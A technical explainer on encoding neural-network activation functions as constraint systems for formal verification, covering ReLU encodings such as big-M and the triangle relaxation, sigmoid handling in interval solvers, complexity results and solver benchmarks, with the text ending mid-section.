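# Encoding neural-network activations as constraints: compositional and approximating methods and what they cost to verify

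## How a question about a network becomes a constraint system

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computer, that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range. Such a proof covers the whole range, which usually contains infinitely many inputs, whereas engineers mostly test networks on large samples. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network that performs well on a large sample can still fail on inputs unlike those in the sample.

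One way to get such a proof is to describe the network and the desired behavior as a constraint system, which is a set of equations, inequalities and logical conditions. A general-purpose program called a constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella. Most of a network translates into constraints exactly, but the activation functions often do not. How they are encoded affects both how long the solver runs and how far one can trust its answer.

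### Neurons, layers and activation functions

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, …, xₙ that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight that training has set, and adds the products together with a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies its activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer often skips this step and outputs its weighted sums directly. Three activation functions matter most here:

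- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1
- tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between −1 and 1

A weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function, and a chain of affine functions is also affine. Without activation functions, a deep network could therefore compute only what a single layer can. ReLU is piecewise linear, with two straight pieces that meet at zero. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, increasing functions that contain the exponential function.

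The running example is a very small network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z₁ = 2x and z₂ = 2x − 1. Both neurons apply the sigmoid σ, and the output is y = σ(z₁) − σ(z₂). The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 0.32.

The claim is true, and this network is small enough to check by hand. Since z₂ is always z₁ − 1, the output is how much the sigmoid rises over an interval of length 1. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so it rises most over the interval centered there, from −0.5 to 0.5. That happens at z₁ = 0.5, or x = 0.25, and gives y = 0.6225 − 0.3775, about 0.245.

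### Asking for a violation

In verification, a property requires that whenever an input x lies in some set X, the network's output f(x) lies in some set Y. For an image classifier, X might contain all images within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y all outputs in which the correct label scores highest. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to advise a train on emergency braking. One of their properties requires the network to advise braking whenever the speed is between 20 and 80 meters per second and the distance to the train ahead is at most 400 meters, the safety margin.

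Such a property covers all inputs, whereas a solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, so the constraints are written to describe a violation. The statement "input condition and network together imply output condition" is true for all values exactly when "input condition and network and *not* output condition" has no solution. If the solver finds the system unsatisfiable, this proves that no input in the range violates the property. If it finds a solution, its value of x is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

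For the running example the system looks like this:

| Constraint | Role |
|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | input condition |
| z₁ = 2x and z₂ = 2x − 1 | pre-activations |
| a₁ = σ(z₁) and a₂ = σ(z₂) | activations |
| y = a₁ − a₂ | output |
| y > 0.32 | negated property |

Negating a simple property can make it more complicated. To show that a digit classifier gives the true digit the highest score, one has to rule out nine alternatives, one for each other digit that might score at least as high. Grundt and colleagues gave the solver each alternative as a separate system, which made 180 systems for 20 images.

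Papers that describe the same underlying search can differ in how they use the word "property" and in what a positive answer means. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses "property" for the condition the solver searches for, so "satisfiable" means the search succeeded. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the query contains an explicitly *unsafe* output condition, and "yes" means that no input produces an output meeting that condition.

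### The activation is where the choice arises

Four of the five rows in the table are linear and can go into a solver unchanged. The same is true of affine layers of any size. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on re-verifying networks after compression, follows the usual layout: variables for the values entering and leaving each neuron, bounds on the inputs, an equation for each weighted sum, a constraint for each activation, and finally the negated property. The system grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. It is exact for real-number arithmetic, but computers round, which complicates checking the verdict.

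The translation is still exact for ReLU because ReLU can be written as a case distinction, where the output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Other functions built from straight pieces work the same way. *SART* (2026), for example, proposes an exact encoding for any activation of the form pz + q|z| + r (ReLU has p = q = ½ and r = 0), but the encoding is not exact for the standard tanh. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) similarly counts an activation as natively supported if it can be written with if-then-else expressions, and excludes GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

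Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this remains true even if no layer has more than four neurons. For smooth activations, nobody knows whether there is an exact method that always finishes. Isac and colleagues showed that, for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, this question is equivalent to one Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

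The undecidability result that Isac and colleagues cite involves both the sine and the exponential functions. Sigmoid and tanh need only the exponential, so this result does not show that the problem is undecidable for networks that use them. The problem is sometimes called undecidable anyway, and *SART* invokes a theorem to that effect about transcendental functions in general. Some special cases are decidable. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying systems with neural controllers, comes with a proof of decidability for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, like the running example, under mild assumptions on their parameters.

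Bournez and colleagues study a version of the problem that allows a small tolerance δ. The verifier must raise an alarm if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and give the all-clear if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, it may do either. With this tolerance, the problem becomes NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, as it is for ReLU.

### Four kinds of solver

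Linear programming (LP) solvers maximize or minimize a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. They are fast, and LPs can be solved in polynomial time. An LP by itself cannot express a choice between two cases, so it cannot encode a ReLU exactly, but it can encode linear bounds on the ReLU's output.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds variables that must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can switch between two cases, which is enough to encode ReLU. However, k such variables have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and a MILP solver may have to work through a large share of them.

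SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept any logical combination of arithmetic constraints. In the basic scheme that Albarghouthi describes, the solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and looks for an assignment that satisfies the formula's logical structure. An arithmetic procedure then checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. For example, "z > 3 and z < 2" passes the first step and fails the second. After a failure, the solver rules out that combination and searches again. For linear arithmetic, SMT and MILP can express the same problems, and either may be faster. SMT solvers can also reason about bits, arrays or text, which helps if the network is one part of a larger program. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) combines a logical search over the cases of each ReLU with an LP solver,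 which it runs on a linear approximation of the network before every new guess.

Interval solvers keep a lower and an upper bound for every variable. They use interval constraint propagation, which takes one constraint at a time and removes values that no solution of that constraint can have. When it can remove no more, the solver splits some variable's range, searches one part, and returns to the other later. The solver iSAT combines this with the logical search of an SMT solver. Interval solvers can handle exponentials because they only need bounds on them. If every part of the search space turns out to be empty, the property holds. Otherwise the solver often stops with a small box that might contain a solution, which Grundt and colleagues call a candidate solution. Gao, Avigad and Clarke's *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) gave this kind of answer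 a precise meaning. Its procedures return either "unsatisfiable", which is conclusive, or "δ-satisfiable", which guarantees only that a solution exists if every equation is allowed an error of up to δ.

### When to believe the answer

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Most methods people use in practice are sound and give up some completeness for speed.

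Definitions of soundness and completeness also vary. Isac and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always terminates. Albarghouthi applies both words to the encoding, which is sound if every behavior of the network is a solution of the constraints, and complete if every solution is a real behavior of the network. If the constraints leave out some behavior, an "unsatisfiable" result does not prove the property, because the missing behavior may include a violation. If they admit extra behavior, "unsatisfiable" is still a proof, but a solution may be a spurious counterexample that the real network does not produce.

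An approximating encoding replaces the activation with a simpler relation. If that relation encloses the true function, proofs about the encoding also hold for the real network. Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, for instance, the encoding allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. This makes it a relaxation, which allows every behavior of the true function and some extra ones.

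Other approximations only resemble the function. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) encodes "hard tanh", which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, on the grounds that most solvers cannot handle exponentials. This is exact if the deployed network uses hard tanh. If the network uses tanh, neither proofs nor counterexamples are guaranteed to carry over, because the two functions differ. At z = 1, for example, hard tanh gives 1 and tanh gives 0.76. The same kind of approximation can produce a false proof in the running example. If each sigmoid is replaced with the line ½ + z/4, cut off at 0 and 1, both hidden neurons output 0 at x = −1, and so does the network. A solver would then confirm that y is at most 0.05 there, although the real value is 0.072.

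The word "compositional" also has two uses. It can refer to the whole network, which is a composition of layers and can be encoded piece by piece, with a formula for each neuron and equations that connect the output of one to the input of the next. Nearly every constraint-based method does this, including the approximating ones. Grundt and colleagues use the word for a single activation. Their solver has no built-in sigmoid, so they build one from operations it does have, writing a = σ(z) as 1 = a · (1 + exp(−z)). They compare this with an approximation by boxes and with a dedicated propagator, which is solver code written to handle the sigmoid in one step. A compositional encoding in the full sense follows the layers and builds each activation exactly from operations the solver supports.

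### What intervals make of the example

The simplest way to bound the output of a network is to push intervals through it from input to output. In the running example x lies in [−1, 1], so z₁ = 2x lies in [−2, 2] and z₂ = 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1]. The sigmoid always rises, so it is enough to apply it to the endpoints:

- a₁ = σ(z₁) lies in [0.1192, 0.8808]
- a₂ = σ(z₂) lies in [0.0474, 0.7311]

The largest possible difference is the top of the first interval minus the bottom of the second, 0.8808 − 0.0474, or about 0.833. The smallest is 0.1192 − 0.7311, or about −0.612. The true output stays between 0.072 and 0.245, so the computed range is more than eight times too wide. The upper bound of 0.833 is correct, but it is so far above 0.32 that it doesn't show whether the output can exceed 0.32.

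Each of the two activation intervals is as tight as it can be, so the slack comes from the subtraction, not the sigmoid. Reaching 0.833 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons read the same x. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, yet for inputs in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

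An interval solver can recover some of the loss by working backward from the negated property. For y to exceed 0.32, a₁ must be above 0.32 + 0.0474 = 0.3674, and a₂ must be below 0.8808 − 0.32 = 0.5608. Inverting the sigmoid turns these into z₁ > −0.543 and z₂ < 0.244, so any violation must have x between about −0.27 and 0.62. This pass removes more than half of the input range, and on what remains the upper bound for y falls from 0.833 to about 0.60. That is still above 0.32, so the solver must make further passes or split the range of x.

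## Encoding the layers and ReLU exactly

Constraints can describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are several ways to write them, and the choice can change the solver's running time by a factor of ten or more. Encoding the network takes three steps: writing down the affine layers, finding a lower and an upper bound for every pre-activation, and encoding the ReLUs whose pre-activations could be either positive or negative within those bounds.

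In this section, the running example's two hidden neurons apply ReLU instead of the sigmoid, and a third neuron takes both of their outputs as input. The input x still lies between −1 and 1.

- a₁ = ReLU(2x) and a₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)
- z₃ = a₁ − a₂ and a₃ = ReLU(z₃)

### One variable per neuron, or one large expression

The usual layout, with separate variables for each neuron's pre-activation and output, is called a full-space formulation. A reduced-space formulation substitutes each layer into the next until only the network's inputs and outputs remain. In full space the example has seven variables: x, three pre-activations and three outputs. In reduced space it has only x and a₃, with a single constraint:

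a₃ = max(0, max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1))

A full-space problem can be much larger than its reduced-space equivalent. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) embedded digit classifiers with smooth activations in an optimization problem to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. For their largest classifier, with 274 million parameters, the full-space problem had about 84,000 variables and 82,000 constraints. The reduced-space problem had about 2,000 variables and 805 constraints, regardless of the classifier's size. At 5 million parameters, the solver took 11,536 seconds in full space and 10 seconds in reduced space on the same processor. Beyond that size, the full-space version exceeded the five-hour limit.

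These times do not apply to verification, because Parker and colleagues used a local solver, which stops once it can find nothing better nearby. Such a solver may find a counterexample, but it cannot prove that none exists. A proof needs bounds that hold over the whole input range, and global solvers derive those bounds from the algebra of the constraints. In this reduced-space version, the network's equations were inside a neural-network library, so the solver could evaluate the network but had no access to its equations. Parker and colleagues call this the method's main disadvantage.

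Reduced space also works for global optimization if the solver has access to the formula. In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018), the reduced-space search covers only the optimization variables, such as the network's inputs, whereas the full-space search also needs bounds on every variable inside the network. The reduced-space formulation should therefore help most when a large network has few inputs. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) points out that there are many formulations in between, because one can choose which internal variables to keep.

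Most exact ReLU encodings are close to full space. They often drop the pre-activation variable and write the weighted sum directly into the ReLU's constraints, which has no drawback. They keep a variable for each ReLU's output because substituting past a ReLU produces nested maxima like the one above and leaves the solver without separate neurons to bound or split into cases.

Two affine layers with no activation between them can be merged into one, but merging does not always save work. Suppose 1,000 values feed a layer of 10 neurons, which feeds a layer of 1,000. The two layers have 20,000 weights in total, but multiplying their weight matrices produces a single layer with a million.

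### Bounding the pre-activations

Several of the encodings below need numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the range. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to find them, bounding every neuron in one pass through the network. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the reverse.

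In the example, a₁ lies in [0, 2] and a₂ in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts z₃ = a₁ − a₂ in [−1, 2]. As with the sigmoids, this ignores that both neurons have the same input x. The true range is [0, 1], since z₃ is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there because both ReLUs grow at the same rate beyond that point.

Minimizing and then maximizing z₃ subject to the constraints for the earlier layers gives that range. If those layers have an exact MILP encoding, the bounds are exact too, but each neuron requires solving two optimization problems, each of which may be hard. Solving linear relaxations of these problems takes less computation but gives somewhat looser bounds.

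Tight bounds matter partly because they remove neurons from the problem. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU never changes its input, so a = z replaces it. If u ≤ 0, its output is always 0, so the neuron can be removed. Both kinds of neuron are called stable, and MILP encodings need binary variables only for the unstable ones, as in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). In the example, exact bounds show that the third neuron is stable. Interval bounds are too loose to show this, so the solver has to check a case that never occurs.

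The number of stable neurons depends heavily on training. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) trained the same small digit classifier with and without L1 regularization, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. They allowed each pixel of an image to change by up to 0.1. From the bounds alone, they could remove 27.8% of the ReLUs in the ordinary network and 73.1% in the regularized one. The regularized network was also slightly more accurate, at 98.0% against 97.2%. With the same encoding and default solver settings, average solving time fell from 1,233 to 435 seconds. Some of that speedup may come from the smaller weights themselves, since the experiment did not separate their effect from that of removing more ReLUs.

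### Four ways to write an unstable ReLU

Suppose we have only the interval bounds for the third neuron, so z lies in [−1, 2]. The table shows four exact ways to write a = ReLU(z). The binary variable d in the second row indicates whether the neuron is active.

| Encoding | Constraints | Needs bounds on z? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | (z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z < 0 and a = 0) | No |
| Big-M | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2d, a ≤ z + (1 − d), d is 0 or 1 | Yes |
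| Complementarity | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0 | No |
| Native max | a = max(0, z) | No |

The disjunction suits SMT solvers, which accept "or" directly. *MUC-G4* uses this form. The if-then-else expression "if z > 0 then z else 0" is equivalent and shorter.

The big-M encoding expresses the same choice with linear inequalities and one binary variable, so any MILP solver can use it. If d = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, and together with a ≥ z this forces a = z. Since a cannot be negative, z cannot be either. If d = 0, then a ≤ 0 forces a = 0, and a ≥ z forces z ≤ 0. In each case, the bounds make the inequality that does not apply harmless: with d = 1, a ≤ 2d only requires a ≤ 2, which is true anyway. For general bounds, the two upper inequalities are

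a ≤ u·d and a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

The name comes from the large constant, traditionally M, that switches an inequality off. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact whenever the bounds are valid, and that combining it across neurons encodes the whole network exactly. If the bounds are invalid, the solver may report "unsatisfiable" for a property that is false. For example, entering u = 1 for a neuron that can reach 2 excludes every input with z above 1, including any that violate the property.

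The complementarity constraint requires at least one of a and a − z to be zero. If a = 0, then a ≥ z means z is at most 0. If a = z, then a ≥ 0 means z is at least 0. This encoding needs neither bounds nor a binary variable, but it is quadratic, and quadratic problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) uses it to describe the network exactly, then relaxes the whole problem to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable in polynomial time. The relaxation can admit spurious counterexamples, so the method is incomplete.

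A native max constraint leaves the solver to distinguish the two cases internally. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, list it as an alternative to big-M for both ReLU and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. The constraint is convenient and removes the risk of entering a wrong M. The solver may still need bounds, because MILP solvers typically rewrite the maximum with binary variables before they start.

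One hybrid encoding, proposed by Fischetti and Jo in 2018, splits the pre-activation z into a positive part a and a negative part s, so that z = a − s with both at least 0. Two implications then allow only one part to be nonzero: if d = 0 then a ≤ 0, and if d = 1 then s ≤ 0. MILP solvers accept such implications as "indicator constraints".

### From big-M to the triangle

To avoid trying every combination of binary variables, MILP solvers first let each d take any value between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting linear program, which is much easier. If this relaxed system has no solution, neither does the original.

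Dropping integrality changes the ReLU into a region. The inequality a ≤ 2d requires d to be at least a/2, and a ≤ z + (1 − d) requires d to be at most z + 1 − a. A suitable d therefore exists only if

a/2 ≤ z + 1 − a, which simplifies to a ≤ 2(z + 1)/3

The requirement that d lie between 0 and 1 adds nothing new. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this leaves a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the first coordinate is z and the second is a. The two lower sides are the ReLU itself. The upper side is the straight line between its endpoints. For general bounds the upper side is

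a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This "triangle relaxation" is also called the Planet relaxation, after the verifier in which Ehlers used it. It is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between the two bounds, so no relaxation that uses only linear inequalities in z and a can be tighter.

The triangle is widest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to 2/3. With bounds ten times as loose, [−10, 20], it would allow anything up to 6.67, and the triangle's area would be a hundred times as large. The encoding with a binary d would still be exact, but the solver uses the relaxation to discard large parts of the search at once, so loose bounds leave it with more cases to examine. Very large constants can also make the solver's rounding errors more serious.

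The triangle also gives the cheaper kind of optimized bound. In the example, z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [−3, 1], so the upper sides of the first two triangles are a₁ ≤ x + 1 and a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Minimizing and maximizing a₁ − a₂ under these constraints yields the following:

| Method | Bounds on z₃ | Most the relaxed ReLU allows at z₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 2] | 0.67 |
| Linear program with triangles | [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.375 |
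| MILP | [0, 1] | 0 (the neuron is stable) |

Smooth activations have no triangle of this exact kind, but linear bounds can enclose them in a similar way.

### What big-M misses when a neuron has several inputs

The triangle is the tightest convex description of how a ReLU's output depends on its pre-activation. But big-M can be loose in describing how the output depends on the neuron's individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues show this with the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs lie in [0, 1], so the pre-activation lies in [−1.5, 0.5].

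At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0. The relaxed big-M encoding allows an output of 0.25, with d = 0.5. Every true input-output pair of this neuron also satisfies a ≤ 0.5·x₂, which forces the output to 0 at this point. Big-M does not imply this inequality, because its upper bounds on the output depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum. They give the same bound for every input that produces −0.5, even though this one is at a corner of the input range, where the tightest convex region allows only the true output.

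The gap between the relaxed big-M encoding and the tightest convex relaxation can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a ReLU neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half are set to 1 and half to −1, the sum and the true output are both 0. The tightest convex relaxation also allows only 0, but relaxed big-M allows outputs up to 50.

One remedy, the extended formulation, gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, split into a part for the active case and a part for the inactive case. This is as tight as possible for a single neuron, but it adds many variables. By Anderson and colleagues' formulas, a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 ReLUs needs 984 continuous variables with big-M and 89,384 with the extended formulation.

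Their alternative adds no variables and is equally tight, but it has one inequality for every subset of a neuron's inputs, or 2¹⁰⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. No solver could store that many, so the solver starts with big-M and adds inequalities, known as cuts, only as it needs them. A simple procedure finds the inequality that the current solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs.

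Anderson and colleagues tried these formulations on their two digit classifiers, each with 692 ReLUs, using 100 verification problems per classifier. They ran Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem. The table gives average times (shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values).

| Formulation | Ordinary network | L1-regularized network |
|---|---|---|
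| Big-M plus the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M, default solver settings | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M, all cuts switched off | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |

On the ordinary network, default big-M ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems, and the extended formulation on 19. On the regularized network, big-M did better than the extended formulation. Big-M benefits when stable neurons remove binary variables, whereas the extended formulation seems to gain little. The cuts helped on both networks. The experiment used an old version of Gurobi (7.5.2) and networks that were small even at the time, so the ranking is more informative than the times.

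Some formulations lie between the two extremes. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) divides a neuron's inputs into groups and treats the weighted sum of each group as one variable. Using a single group is equivalent to big-M, and using one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. According to the paper, tighter formulations can be slower than big-M because the solver must solve a harder linear program at every step of the search. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues report in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025) that an intermediate number of groups can outperform both extremes.

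Even a perfect description of each neuron leaves a gap between the computed and true bounds of the network as a whole. The example's first two neurons have only one input each, so their triangles are as tight as possible, but the linear program still put z₃ in [−0.5, 1.5], an interval twice as wide as the true one. To close that gap, a method must either describe several neurons jointly, which quickly comes to require a great deal of computation, or split the problem into cases.

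### Searching the activation patterns

An activation pattern records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Within one pattern the network is affine, so a single linear program can determine whether a violation exists there. A network with n unstable ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns.

Most activation patterns usually never occur. In the example, the second neuron can be active only if the first is, so the first two neurons have three possible patterns instead of four. If a network has two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches between inactive and active along a line in the input plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, whereas 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) cites the general result that, for a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number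 of neurons. This bound helps little for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, because the exponent is also in the hundreds.

Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, found that inputs could trigger only about 1% of the activation patterns in their test networks. They list the possible patterns first and then check the property on each. For a network with 19 ReLUs and 524,288 patterns, testing only complete patterns for feasibility did not finish in five days. Testing the partial pattern after each layer took five hours, or 50 minutes in parallel, because an impossible partial pattern rules out all of its continuations.

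Other solvers avoid listing patterns and split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. The best-known example is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, and temporarily allows violations of the ReLU constraints. Suppose its current solution satisfies all the linear constraints but has z = 1 and a = 0 for some neuron. Reluplex changes a to 1 or z to 0, then restores any linear constraints that the change broke. Often this succeeds without any splitting. Reluplex splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only if it needs more than a preset number of repairs. Its successor, Marabou, keeps this lazy splitting and also accepts other piecewise-linear activations.

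A small proof shows why it pays to wait. Suppose the claim is that a₃ never exceeds 1.2 in the example, with the interval bounds [−1, 2] for z₃. The relaxation alone allows a₃ up to 1.67, so it does not settle the question. Now split the first neuron:

- If it is inactive, then a₁ = 0 and z₃ is at most 0. The triangle limits a₃ to 0.67, and this case is closed.
- If it is active, then z₃ is at most 1, but the triangle still allows a₃ up to 1.33. Splitting the third neuron finishes the proof. Either a₃ = 0, or a₃ = z₃, which is at most 1.

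The proof needs three final cases instead of eight and never splits the second neuron. MILP solvers do much the same kind of search through branch and bound, where the binary variable d serves as the case distinction.

Solvers can also learn from a case that fails. In an example in *MUC-G4*, the solver finds a contradiction after fixing the states of three neurons. It then looks for the smallest set of these assumptions that still produces the contradiction. Assuming that one of the neurons is inactive is enough, which rules out four of the eight activation patterns.

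### How much the choice of encoding and solver matters

*Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) compares the Fischetti–Jo encoding with a version of big-M that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake had used for robustness checks. For each hidden neuron, Fischetti–Jo needs two continuous variables, one binary variable and five constraints. Tjeng's encoding needs one fewer continuous variable and one fewer constraint.

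The task was to explain a network's decisions by finding a minimal set of input features that guarantees the same prediction whatever the other features are. For each feature in turn, the MILP solver CPLEX had to prove that dropping it could not change the prediction, or find an input for which it did. Each check is an ordinary verification query. The experiments used 12 datasets and networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

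Fewer variables did not make the queries faster. Fischetti–Jo had the lower average time on seven of the 12 datasets, Tjeng's encoding had the lower time on three, and they tied on two. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between instances. On one dataset, for example, the averages were 0.51 and 0.54 seconds. Tjeng's encoding was quicker to set up on 11 datasets, by up to 18%. Set-up includes solving the optimization problems that bound each neuron, and it usually took longer than an explanation. It took about 3 to 7 seconds, while the average explanation took less than 3.5 seconds on all but one dataset. However, set-up is needed only once per network, and every later query can reuse the bounds.

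In a second experiment, on one dataset and with a single hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, queries ran 8% to 41% faster with Tjeng's encoding. The advantage disappeared with two layers. On this evidence, both encodings remain reasonable choices. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still uses the Fischetti–Jo encoding, with Gurobi, and obtained all 3,755 of its explanations for small ReLU networks, averaging 0.06 to 0.31 seconds each depending on the type of explanation.

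Changing the solver had much larger effects. Gross and colleagues encoded the same problem for the SMT solver Z3 and for Gurobi: whether an attacker who picks at random from a few prepared image changes can fool a group of classifiers often enough. Of the 14 benchmarks in their comparison, Z3 finished four within two hours each and Gurobi finished 13. On the four that both finished, Z3 took 156 to 403 seconds and Gurobi took 44 to 101. Z3 found attacks in those four cases but never proved that a group was robust, which Gurobi did twice.

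Part of Gurobi's lead over Z3 may reflect Z3's weakness on this kind of arithmetic, so that lead does not show that MILP encodings are always better than SMT encodings. Böing and colleagues gave two SMT solvers the same verification task, on a network with 38 ReLUs. MathSAT needed 43 minutes and Z3 needed 5.9 days, about 200 times as long. The problem that Gross and colleagues studied also contains products of probabilities and losses, which the two encodings handle differently, so it does not isolate the effect of the ReLUs.

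### Why no encoding removes the difficulty

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete whichever encoding one uses. The problem is in NP because, given the right activation pattern, a linear program can find a violating input in polynomial time. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved that it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP by showing that ReLU networks can express 3-SAT. This is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that at least one of the three alternatives in every clause holds.

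A short version of the argument needs only one hidden layer. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable, and let its output be the sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each variable x, add x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- For each clause, add a ReLU that is 0 only if the clause holds. For "p or q or not r", this is ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

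The output is never negative, and it reaches 0 exactly when the inputs are a true/false assignment that satisfies the formula. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT. Proving that a property *holds* is the complement of this problem, so some papers, including *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, call verification coNP-hard.

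NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers have become much faster in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites analyses finding that better algorithms and hardware have together made leading MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network with k inputs and ℓ layers can produce a positive output. A known algorithm solves this in roughly N^((ℓ − 1)k) time, where N is the size of the problem in bits. This is polynomial in N when k and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows with both.

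## Building smooth activations from basic operations

ReLU networks are hard to verify because they have so many combinations of cases, but each case is linear. Sigmoid and tanh have no linear cases, so a solver that treats them exactly has to reason about the exponential function. Some solvers have an exponential operator but no sigmoid, so their users must build the sigmoid from the available operations. They can do this in several mathematically equivalent ways, which can lead an interval solver to very different bounds.

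### A sigmoid as a chain of small constraints

Grundt and colleagues write the sigmoid as 1 = a · (1 + exp(−z)) because iSAT does not support division. An interval solver works on one operation at a time, so the equation becomes four constraints with three auxiliary variables, here called n, p and s. By this count, a network with 500 hidden neurons, the largest in their train-braking tests, needs 1,500 auxiliary variables.

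Interval constraint propagation runs through the chain in both directions. The table shows this for the first neuron of the running example, whose pre-activation z₁ lies in [−2, 2]. Forward propagation starts from that range and moves down the table. Backward propagation starts from the earlier result that any violation requires a₁ > 0.3674, and moves up.

| Constraint | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
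| n = −z₁ | n in [−2, 2] | z₁ > −0.543 |
| p = exp(n) | p in [0.135, 7.389] | n < 0.543 |
| s = 1 + p | s in [1.135, 8.389] | p < 1.722 |
| a₁ · s = 1 | a₁ in [0.119, 0.881] | s < 2.722 |

The forward pass gives the exact range of the sigmoid on [−2, 2], and the backward pass gives the same bound on z₁ as inverting the sigmoid. Splitting the function into four steps loses no precision because z₁ occurs only once in the formula.

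### A propagator for the whole function

A dedicated propagator covers the same ground in one step. The sigmoid is continuous and always increasing, so the endpoints of one interval determine the endpoints of the other. Suppose z lies in [l, u] and a lies in [c, d]. The propagator that Grundt and colleagues added to iSAT has two functions:

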